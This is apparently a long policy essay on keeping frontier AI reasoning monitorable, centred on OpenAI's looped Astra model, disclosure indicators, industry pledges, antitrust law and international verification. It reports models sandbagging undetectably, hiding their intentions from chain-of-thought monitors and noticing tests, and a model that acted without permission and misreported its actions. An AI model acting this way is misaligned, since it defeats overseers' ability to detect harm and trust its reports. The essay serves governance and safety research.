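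The results on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, are the most troubling. Sandbagging is hard to detect from a model's actions, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. Reading the model's reasoning would normally help, but Astra could hide its intentions when researchers told it to. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This weakens every other test that depends on the model trying its best.

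OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explained why the company released the model anyway. The worst monitoring results came mainly from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade oversight, and other tests found it less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI had also extended its internal monitoring to the work Astra does with tools for customers, which required significant computing power.

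The argument that better behavior makes up for weaker monitoring is incomplete, because the evidence of better behavior depends partly on monitorability, which had declined. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed this awareness and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. But it could remove only the cases in which a model had written down its suspicion, and a model that writes less may suspect a test without mentioning it.

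OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not give a figure for the limit or say who would decide that a model had reached it, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had broken the promise.

### What remains unknown about the cause

OpenAI has confirmed the fall in monitorability, the increase in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and the limit of twice GPT-4's depth. It has also confirmed that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI was still investigating why when it released Astra.

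The looping itself is less certain. Kahn states it as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers described limiting how far they used the looped design. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra loops. Estimates of the number of loops are guesses. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* suggests two to four. Outsiders also don't know the largest number of loops OpenAI used in training, or whether later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored.

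OpenAI's statement that architecture does not explain the change applied only to Astra's control over its chain of thought, not to the jump in what the model can do without one. OpenAI found that this control and the ability to work without a chain of thought rise together, but this doesn't establish that either causes the other. OpenAI links the wider loss of monitorability mostly to Astra having less need and less tendency to write out its reasoning, which leaves open whether looping contributed. Testing that would require training two models that are identical except that only one is looped, which outsiders could not do at Astra's scale.

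The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't settle the matter either. The outside test put Astra's limit at seven times GPT-4's, as well as four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* concludes that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor proxy for what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. That seems right, but the result does not point to a hidden architectural change, because a newer model may have learned to use the same number of steps better.

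### The fear of a precedent

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about what other companies would do. If OpenAI could loop Astra's layers without losing customers, rivals might copy the method and take it further. They had an incentive to do so, since businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier models and recurrent depth promised to make those models more efficient.

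The number of loops may not keep rising. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, calls looping a tiny architectural tweak and notes that the makers of Nanbeige 4.2 found two passes to be the best trade-off, with barely any gain from more. Research models have also used fewer loops as they have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to two in the model of Gao and colleagues. But these choices reflect how many loops were worth the computation with the training methods of 2025 and 2026. If a better method made 20 loops worthwhile, a developer could point to Astra as evidence that the industry had already accepted looping.

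The precedent set by the release may matter more than the model's architecture. OpenAI found a substantial decline in monitorability, published the finding and sold the model, all within the Frontier Model Forum's norms. A rival whose model became less monitorable for a different reason could do the same.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic disclosed

Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, reported a decline. Davies and Bearman quote its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes monitoring as "more challenging compared to past models". Google DeepMind still considered the model's reasoning legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. For reasoning of equal length, the model had no more control over its reasoning than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

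Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview when testers used the prompt that worked best. Its automated audits also keep finding reasoning that does not reflect what the model did, though less of it in more capable models.

Astra's decline looks the steepest from these descriptions, but the comparison is weak because each company used its own tests and measured its model against its own predecessor. A company whose earlier model was already hard to monitor could truthfully report a small change. None of the companies published an exact depth, so outsiders could not tell whether Astra was unusually deep. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody would have complained if Anthropic had built an ordinary model with 180 layers, even if Astra's loops made it no deeper than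 that.

### Five indicators and an audit

Davies and Bearman want to make such comparisons possible. They say monitoring works only if five conditions hold. The chain of thought has to exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people have to be able to read it, and it has to reflect the model's actual computation. A monitor also has to catch harmful behavior by reading it, and do so better than by watching actions alone.

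They collected 21 possible disclosures from research papers and developers' reports. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how much it would reveal about monitorability, whether a tested way to measure it exists, whether an outsider could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how willing the developer would be to publish it. They then chose the best candidate for each condition, even when a candidate for another condition had scored higher.

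| Condition | Chosen indicator | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning exists in text and is necessary | Access to raw reasoning for qualified outsiders | 22 |
| | Relevant details of the architecture | 17 |
| People can read it | Legibility rating | 18 |
| It reflects the computation | Three kinds of faithfulness test | 19 to 20 |
| Monitors catch harm | Share of harmful behavior that evades the monitor | 19 |
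| It adds to watching actions | Gain in detection from reading the reasoning | 16 |

The architecture details and the access to raw reasoning count as one indicator. Davies and Bearman added the architecture details because a looped model may keep producing text it no longer needs, and someone with access only to the text could not tell.

Checking whether written reasoning is faithful takes several tests because it can be unfaithful in different ways. Testers can plant hints to detect invented justifications and reword the text to detect a hidden code. A model may also need the extra computing time that writing provides but not the words themselves, so testers alter the words and check whether the answer gets worse.

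Uplift is the gain in detection from reading a model's reasoning. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful acts by watching actions alone and 85% when it also reads the chain of thought, the uplift is 25 percentage points. Uplift can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because watching actions has become more effective. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's actions became easier to monitor, while a monitor that used both actions and reasoning did worse. Both changes reduced the uplift. Somebody who saw only the smaller uplift might have missed that overall detection had fallen.

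The scoring system favors disclosures that developers could make without much trouble. Disclosing whether training put pressure on the chain of thought got full marks for informativeness but only 12 points in total, because it scored one or two on every other question. As a result, the chosen indicators are much better at showing that monitorability has fallen than at explaining why. The scores also depend on a few people's judgment. One researcher assigned them and another reviewed them, with advice from about ten outside experts, and each scale defined only its highest and lowest scores.

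Davies and Bearman then compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies as fully disclosing uplift and partly disclosing everything else. A company could get a partial rating for testing only one kind of task, publishing the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or giving a summary instead of the data.

The audit supports the claim that developers could report all five indicators, since all three companies already report something on each. But the companies received identical ratings, so a customer or legislator can't use them to judge which company has been most open or whose models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman leave developers free to choose their own tests, partly so that companies can't train for a known benchmark. That freedom also makes companies harder to compare and lets them choose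 flattering tests. A few shared tests, changed regularly and kept secret beforehand, would reduce both problems, though somebody independent would have to run them.

### Redwood Research's requests

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research asked companies to report the depth of their models, share evidence about monitorability for outside review, and publish a policy on architectures that could make models harder to monitor.

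The depth report would include the largest depth among near-frontier models in real use and the typical depth of the models a company's own staff use most. This would prevent a company from publishing only the depth of a modest public product while its researchers relied on a much deeper one. Companies would also report whether their agents exchange internal states.

Redwood Research proposes gathering evidence through tests that put increasing pressure on the model to hide a harmful task. Testers would first simply instruct the model not to get caught, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade detection. OpenAI's published tests of Astra relied on instructions, so they may understate how well the model could evade detection after training. Researchers would also study misbehavior that happened naturally and look for the largest steps in the model's plan that it never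 wrote down. In a more ambitious version, they would build models with known hidden motives and test whether investigators could identify each motive, what triggers it and what kind of training produced it.

The architecture policy would do most to fix the problem with the phrase "all else equal". A company would publish which designs it thinks could make its models harder to monitor, what evidence would convince it that a particular design does not, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much research computing and how many researchers it devotes to such designs. Outsiders could then object before the company committed to one of them.

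Suppose a company wrote that it would accept a 5% loss of performance to avoid a ten-point fall in a monitor's detection rate. These figures are invented, and a real policy would need several of them. If the company later released a model that missed 20% more harmful acts in exchange for a 3% gain, anyone could see that it had broken its policy. The company could change the policy, but Redwood Research wants all changes to be public. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind made a related proposal on September 16. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, they proposed that a developer that moves away from written reasoning should have to show that monitorability has not suffered.

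### Reputation and assurance to rivals

Davies and Bearman expect disclosure to work without forbidding anything, partly through reputation, because a company that publishes worse results may face criticism. They also expect it to assure each developer that its rivals are still accepting the drawbacks of readable reasoning.

Astra's release gives some evidence about how well reputational pressure works. OpenAI's figures attracted critical coverage and questions from a US senator. Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), presented the model as part of a wider pattern of AI leaders warning about their own technology. Transformer described it as a model that researchers could neither understand nor confidently control. OpenAI still released it, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

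The timing made the test especially hard to pass. Only two days separated the first press report from the release, and the monitoring results came out with the model. By then, withdrawing the model would have been a public failure as well as a commercial loss. Criticism could realistically affect only the next model, or a company that had expected it months earlier. Reports on internal prototypes, as Redwood Research proposes, would let outsiders apply pressure while the design was still fairly easy to change.

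OpenAI reportedly limited Astra's recurrence to keep its reasoning legible. Concern for its reputation may have influenced that decision before outsiders could see any effect, and OpenAI might have used more recurrence if nobody had been watching. But OpenAI also depends on readable reasoning for its own safety work, and extra loops use more compute. The case doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

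OpenAI later scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in its predecessor, according to Financial Express, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The model sometimes acted without permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. OpenAI thus canceled a launch over misbehavior it had observed, but not over a reduced ability to observe misbehavior. If monitorability keeps falling, the company will have fewer chances to find the kind of evidence that led it to cancel the GPT-6.1 launch.

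Assurance works differently because its audience is the other developers. In the earlier game with an expected penalty of 1.5, a developer keeps its reasoning readable if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. At 60%, it expects a payoff of 1.8 from staying readable and 1.7 from switching, so it stays. If a rumor that the rival is building neuralese lowers its estimate to 40%, it expects 1.2 from staying and 1.3 from switching, so it switches even if the rumor is false.

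Pachocki was trying to prevent this sort of reaction. A verified figure for Astra's depth would probably have helped more than a comparison with a model whose depth is secret. However, a developer that learns from accurate disclosure that a competitor has adopted a deeper architecture has better grounds for switching than one that has heard only rumors. Disclosure therefore helps preserve readable reasoning when companies are complying but doubt each other. If one company has already stopped complying, disclosure may lead the rest to stop sooner unless something else penalizes them for it.

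### Whether disclosure punishes the candid

Much of the criticism of Astra relied on numbers that OpenAI had chosen to publish. A company that ran fewer tests, or kept the results private, would have given reporters less to quote. Other developers may conclude that they should avoid measuring monitorability too carefully. If they do, a disclosure norm would leave the public knowing less than before, and the company that followed the norm most faithfully would have the worst reputation.

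The objection is strong, but Astra is an imperfect example of it. The first criticism followed a leak about its architecture, before OpenAI published the system card. If OpenAI had already been reporting verified depths, it could have answered the leak with a figure that people had reason to trust. Publishing also brought benefits that had little to do with punishment. Within two weeks, outside researchers had used the results to make detailed proposals, and OpenAI had revised the card to explain the limits of its alignment tests more fully.

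OpenAI's experience in November suggests the opposite. It published the perplexity of its models over several years, and Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Researchers who often criticize OpenAI praised the decision, as thezvi records in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thanked the company and added that it had shared more than Anthropic. But publishing the figures also advertised how good OpenAI's models had become, so the praise is weak evidence that a company would be thanked for publishing bad news about monitoring.

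Silence would protect a company less if everyone knew that it had run the same tests as its rivals. A developer with good results would publish them, and readers would suspect the others of hiding bad ones. Developers with middling results would then have a reason to publish too, to avoid being grouped with the worst. This does not work while each company designs its own tests and nobody outside knows which ones it ran. It would also fail if customers and investors didn't care about the results.

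Companies could reduce the penalty for candor by publishing the same measurements on the same date, after an outsider had checked them. Critics could help by distinguishing companies that act on a decline they report from those that don't. OpenAI could give critics a way to judge by putting a number on its "limit" before it tests the next model. However, it would then be accepting a constraint that its rivals had not, and it couldn't make them accept one through disclosure alone.

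## Agreements between developers and between states

Unlike disclosure by one company, an agreement can bind several developers at once. How strongly it binds them depends on who joins, when a member can leave, and what a member loses by breaking the agreement.

### From joint statements to treaties

| Form | Who joins | What allows withdrawal | What punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Company heads or employees | Nothing; a signer can simply stop | Criticism |
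| Conditional pledge | Developers | A rival's failure to do the same | Criticism, and rivals dropping their own promises |
| Contract with an auditor | Developers and the auditor | Notice, on terms the contract sets | Payments fixed in advance |
| Treaty | States, which then bind their own companies | Formal notice, often a few months | Sanctions or retaliation between states; legal penalties for companies |

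On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a joint statement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord sets no limit on how a company builds a model, so a signatory could move to latent reasoning without breaching it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and the accord's main use for readable reasoning is that they could discuss a depth limit at those meetings.

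Employees of the leading developers had asked for less two months earlier. In a letter that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, probably in part because it required nothing of them. Developers could take the same approach to readable reasoning by funding verification tools first and negotiating a limit later. They would have to negotiate fairly soon, however, because a limit is easiest to accept while no company knows whether it will have the best opaque design.

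A conditional pledge protects a developer from being the only one to keep its word, and developers have written such conditions into their safety rules. Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company loosened this promise in 2026 and no longer has to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, connects this clause to each company's reluctance to slow down first. Conditions like Anthropic's protect the public least in a close race. If the top three developers are within two months of one another and a "significant" lead means three months, none of them would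 have to pause.

A contract could set a penalty for each breach. Suppose every member deposits $2 billion with a neutral bank and forfeits $200 million for each quarter in which it uses a forbidden design. For ten quarters, this would cancel the gain of the developer in the earlier example, which saves $200 million a quarter. A developer that saved $800 million a quarter would still profit from the breach. American courts are also reluctant to enforce a contractual penalty far above the likely loss, and it is very hard to estimate how much one company loses when another's model becomes harder to read.

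The auditor also needs to be independent. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. Aditya Sinha adds in The New Indian Express that bank examiners work for the supervisor, while the company being evaluated invites and hires the AI evaluator. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. An auditor paid that much has a reason not to upset its client. The problem would be smaller if the members paid into a common fund and somebody else chose the auditor.

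States have more power over companies than companies have over one another, but states can still withdraw from treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lets any member leave on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A government that thought a rival state was about to gain a decisive advantage from opaque AI could easily invoke a similar clause in an AI treaty.

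### A sample pledge and its exit clause

A short pledge using the higher of the two depth thresholds proposed earlier might read:

> 1. We will not train a general-purpose model, for sale or for our own use, with an opaque serial depth above 100,000 by Redwood Research's method of counting.
> 2. An outside evaluator will check each model's depth before we train it and again before anyone uses it, and will publish whether we complied.
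> 3. We may leave this pledge if a competitor gains a significant advantage from a model above the limit.

The first two clauses are fairly precise, but the third would let a member leave almost whenever it liked, because it doesn't specify which competitors count or who decides whether an advantage is significant. A member that wanted to leave could have cited the first press report about Astra's looping, even though the model was probably far below 100,000.

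The clause also becomes easier to trigger as the number of competitors grows. If each outside developer has a 10% chance of crossing the limit in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 72% with twelve. Most of the twelve would be too far behind to threaten anybody's business. A better clause would ignore them:

> 3. We may exceed the limit only if the evaluator finds it more likely than not that another developer is using a model that exceeds it and does at least as well as our best model on tests we named when we signed. We will publish the finding and then wait 90 days before we start training. We will go no deeper than the other developer's model. If the other developer returns to the limit, we will do the same with our next model.

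A rumor would no longer be enough, and neither would an opaque model that performed poorly. Without the rule about matching depth, one departure would release everyone. If a rival reached a depth of 150,000, the other members could match it, but they couldn't go straight to the millions that full latent reasoning involves. Naming the tests in advance partly answers the researcher Nathan Lambert's objection, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, that nobody can measure the frontier. But tests go out of date, so members would have to agree on replacements every year or so.

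The revised clause still has a serious weakness, because the evaluator can inspect only the companies that have signed, and a developer outside the pledge has no reason to reveal its model's depth. Suppose such a developer releases an unusually cheap model that writes very little. The model may have an opaque design, or it may simply have better training data. If the evaluator needs proof of an opaque design, members must keep their promise while a rival may be pulling ahead. If suspicion is enough, the pledge can collapse because of a mistake. A standard of "more likely than not" is a compromise, but it makes the pledge depend on the evaluator's guess, and every member that wanted to leave would lobby the evaluator to conclude that the design is opaque.

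The 90-day wait also restrains a member less than it appears to. The pledge covers only general-purpose models, so a company could perfect an opaque design on small experimental models and have it ready when the wait began. Forbidding those experiments would be worse, since researchers need them to learn how to monitor such designs. Members could instead report how much computing power they use for the experiments.

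### When a joint limit counts as collusion

Two developers that sign such a pledge are competitors agreeing not to sell a certain kind of product. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, without hearing any justification, and judge the rest under the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could classify an agreement to slow AI development as an output restriction, which is illegal per se if its only purpose is to restrict output. Lawfare raises the same concern about a pause, which resembles a detailed agreement about when competitors will bring products to market.

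An agreement whose purpose is safety would not necessarily be lawful under the rule of reason either. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight also cite, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. AI developers would therefore need to do more than show that opaque models are dangerous. They might argue that readable reasoning makes a product better for customers who have to audit it, or that common tests help buyers compare products.

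A readability pledge is easier to defend legally than a pause because each company still sets its own prices and release dates. But the pledge would keep one production method, latent reasoning, off the market. If latent reasoning were three times as efficient, a customer could complain that the developers had agreed to use three times the computing they needed. The customer would have lost nothing if there were no efficiency gain. The legal risk therefore grows with the monitorability tax (the efficiency given up to keep reasoning readable), and so does a developer's temptation to leave the agreement.

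A European case gives some idea of which agreements competition law might forbid. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. By agreeing on tank sizes, the companies had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission treated this joint limit on product design as a cartel, although nobody had fixed a price. AI developers could point out that their agreement would set a minimum standard, whereas the car makers had agreed not to exceed one. They should therefore avoid agreeing on a ceiling for their monitoring efforts, such as a common maximum budget.

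American antitrust law offers partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures and some work on standards under the rule of reason. PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research Program & Joint Venture Antitrust Rules* explains that participants that notify the government can limit their liability in private suits to actual damages instead of triple damages. But the act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts what members may research outside the venture. Developers could use the act to build a depth calculator or a set of monitoring tests together, though a promise to abandon latent reasoning would be much harder to bring under it.

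The American agencies also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and told companies to consult the statutes and case law, according to the American Action Forum. The uncertainty may already limit safety work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and another Lawfare article suggests they may have feared regulators' attention. The Mercatus Center has proposed legal safe harbors for several kinds of collaboration, including safety testing and standards.

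In September 2026, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support, which a footnote specified as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on pace. A waiver confined to pace might not cover a depth limit. However, Holland & Knight note that Amodei's possible subjects for coordination included the nature and structure of training runs. A waiver that used those words would probably cover a depth limit.

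David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected that any company that wants to slow down can do so without permission (*Making AI safer is not impossible*, Hindustan Times). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Sacks is right that a company can act alone, but a waiver would be for companies that will act only if others do. The fear of a cartel is more serious, because companies allowed to discuss product design could start discussing prices or ways to keep newcomers out. A narrow waiver could require that a government official attend the meetings and that minutes be published, and it could expire after two years unless the agencies renewed it.

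Without a waiver, developers could also adopt a common method of counting depth, then each choose and announce its own limit. Holland & Knight draws a similar distinction between agreeing to slow down together and jointly funding safety research while each company sets its own timeline. Companies would run a legal risk if they each signed an identical contract with the same auditor and claimed that they never agreed with one another. Courts call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and they can infer an agreement if each company signed because it expected the others to sign.

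### Limits on pace and on perplexity

A limit on the pace of development would protect readable reasoning only indirectly. Researchers would have more time to improve monitoring, but a developer could use the same time to build a latent design. A proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made on November 30 is more closely connected to readable reasoning. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on flexible limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They suggest using perplexity as the measure, so a cap would also slow the growth in unwritten reasoning that no architecture rule can prevent.

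Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most worrying for readable reasoning, because Astra's control over its own chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning. Developers that could no longer improve pretraining might compensate with more reinforcement learning and make reasoning text less trustworthy. A perplexity cap would have to come with tests of how well models can control their chain of thought.

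### Whether one developer could go first

A company that acts alone needs no antitrust waiver, because the Sherman Act's ban on collusion applies only to agreements. The recent argument about acting alone concerns pauses. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, criticized a position he named "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). He defines its supporters as people who think a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects the race to continue, and who have no plan for what happens then. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026).

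Alexander's objection concerns what happens if both of those fail. In his fallback, Plan C, careful companies stay as far ahead as they can and use their lead to make powerful AI safe before less careful rivals catch up. A company that stops alone loses the lead it would need for this. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi accepts that stopping could damage this plan if carried out in full, but doubts that reasonable versions of stopping would do so on balance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the familiar claim that the good side must accelerate to arrive first.

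Geoffrey Irving, who doubted that the proposed depth limits would offer much protection, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the case for unilateral pauses. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research, and moves the staff to alignment and products. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and offers to adapt it as others join. If the pause does not lead others to do the same, the company resumes training.

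Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do is just an easier version of pausing. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses unilaterally still faces an ambiguous decision, but only after it has done something its rivals can respond to. The exit clause in the sample pledge has the same problem as the conditional promise.

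In some ways, this approach suits readable reasoning better than it suits a pause. Suppose a developer announces that its next two models will have a depth below 17,000, has an evaluator confirm each figure, and says it will reconsider if no named rival has made the same promise by then. It can keep training and selling better models in the meantime. If it starts with a six-month lead and the restriction sets it back one month per model, it will still be four months ahead after the second model, but a setback of three months per model would eliminate the lead.

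Alexander's objection is therefore weak when a developer would give up only a few loops, since the published gains from looping are small and sometimes negative. Readable reasoning would also help with the work that Plan C reserves the lead for, because researchers studying a misbehaving model want to see how it reasoned. Somebody could consistently accept Plan C and want the leading developer to keep its models' reasoning readable. But the objection would apply fully if latent reasoning turns out to be ten times as efficient, because a developer that refused to use it might soon lose its lead.

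A company that adopts a practice first can also influence rivals through hiring. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Readable reasoning seems like a practice that could spread this way, because many safety researchers care about it. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he doesn't measure how often it works or how much the practice burdens the companies that copy it.

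Rivals also have to believe the first mover. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside saw the original date or can tell when the company will be satisfied. A confirmed depth figure is more convincing than a postponed date because an evaluator can inspect what it describes. Depth is also slower to reverse. A company can restart a paused run in a day, but changing a model's architecture can mean another long training run, so a developer has to decide whether rivals have followed before it trains the next model. A public promise to reconsider unless rivals follow could raise competition law concerns again, since regulators may read it as an invitation to collude.

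### Developers outside an American agreement

American companies could all sign an agreement and still face competition from China. Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and ByteDance has published a looped one. A company that joins an agreement cannot recall weights it has already released. Someone else could train the model further and add a path that carries vectors from one token to the next, and the company's agreement would not bind them.

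Open weights make one part of verification easy, because anyone can check the depth of a published model. Getting its developer to accept a limit is harder. Relations between American and Chinese companies are poor. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic accuses some Chinese developers of secretly passing their users' queries to its models to copy the answers. A company with that suspicion will not want to hand raw reasoning to an international inspector. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That response is understandable, since Amodei wants both to slow frontier AI development and to maintain controls on chip exports to China.

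Sinha applies a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to this problem. The model describes a two-player race whose outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. One outcome, called Trust, matches the earlier assurance game between developers. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, convincing the laggard that a catastrophe would be costly ends Subversion, but restricting its chips does not. If this carries over to readable reasoning, evidence that opaque models escape control would do more to bring Chinese developers into an agreement than restricting their chips would.

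After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

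None of these points limits how either country builds its models or requires the models' reasoning to be readable. A negotiator could argue that human control means little if people cannot follow what a system is planning, and could propose readable reasoning as a way to make the phrase more concrete. The incident channel might be a more practical start. After a serious incident, each government could tell the other whether investigators could reconstruct the cause from the model's written reasoning. That would require no inspection and would give both sides evidence about the drawbacks of opaque designs.

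### Why architecture is hard to see from outside

Arms control has worked best where one side could observe the other from a distance. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where detection was much harder. Sinha points out that the ban covered only what could be seen, and that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Anthropic has also acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

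Chips are easier to track than training runs. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, argues that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A state trying to hide such a run would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing something else.

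That argument supports a limit on the size of training runs. It supports a limit on architecture much less, because the same chips can train a readable model or an opaque one. The building and its power consumption may look the same either way. Engineers can add loops or a path for vectors by changing software, even late in training. Inspectors would have to examine code or test the model, and both require the owner's consent.

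### Inspection and secrets

Consent to inspection is difficult to get because an inspector who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten the state being inspected. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman base a general theory on this problem. They argue that where no form of monitoring can assure the other side without endangering the inspected state, states arm themselves even though both would gain from restraint. They found this problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry before the Second World War and in the Cold War.

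The trade-off between verification and secrecy looks especially bad for AI architecture, because the fact that would prove a violation is often itself a trade secret. An inspector can count a country's missiles without learning how to build one. But an inspector who learns how a model passes information between tokens may be able to explain the design to a colleague in a few minutes, and a well-equipped rival could then try it. Inspectors who handled the weights could also steal a finished model.

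One reply is that an inspector can get an answer without seeing the underlying evidence. Nuclear physicists have worked on this problem for decades. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) proposed a way to confirm that a warhead matches a known genuine one without revealing its design. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with the inverse of the pattern that neutrons passing through a real warhead would produce. The two patterns cancel if the inspected object is genuine, so the inspector sees a uniform result unless the object is a fake. The inspector chooses at random which loaded detectors to use on which object, so a host that prepared false ones would risk being caught.

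A depth check could follow the same principle. Engineers from both countries would examine a program that calculates a model's depth and the isolated computer that runs it. The host would load the model's code, the program would report only whether the depth was below 17,000, and the host would then destroy the computer's memory. The inspectors would have to fix the threshold in advance because, although a single yes-or-no answer reveals little, ten answers at thresholds they chose could place the depth in one of 1,024 ranges.

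Inspectors would also need to know that the code belonged to the model in use. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat parts of the run to check that they led to those weights. The inspectors would learn whether the run obeyed the rules without seeing the data or the code. If the rules included a depth limit, the same process could detect a path that engineers added late in training.

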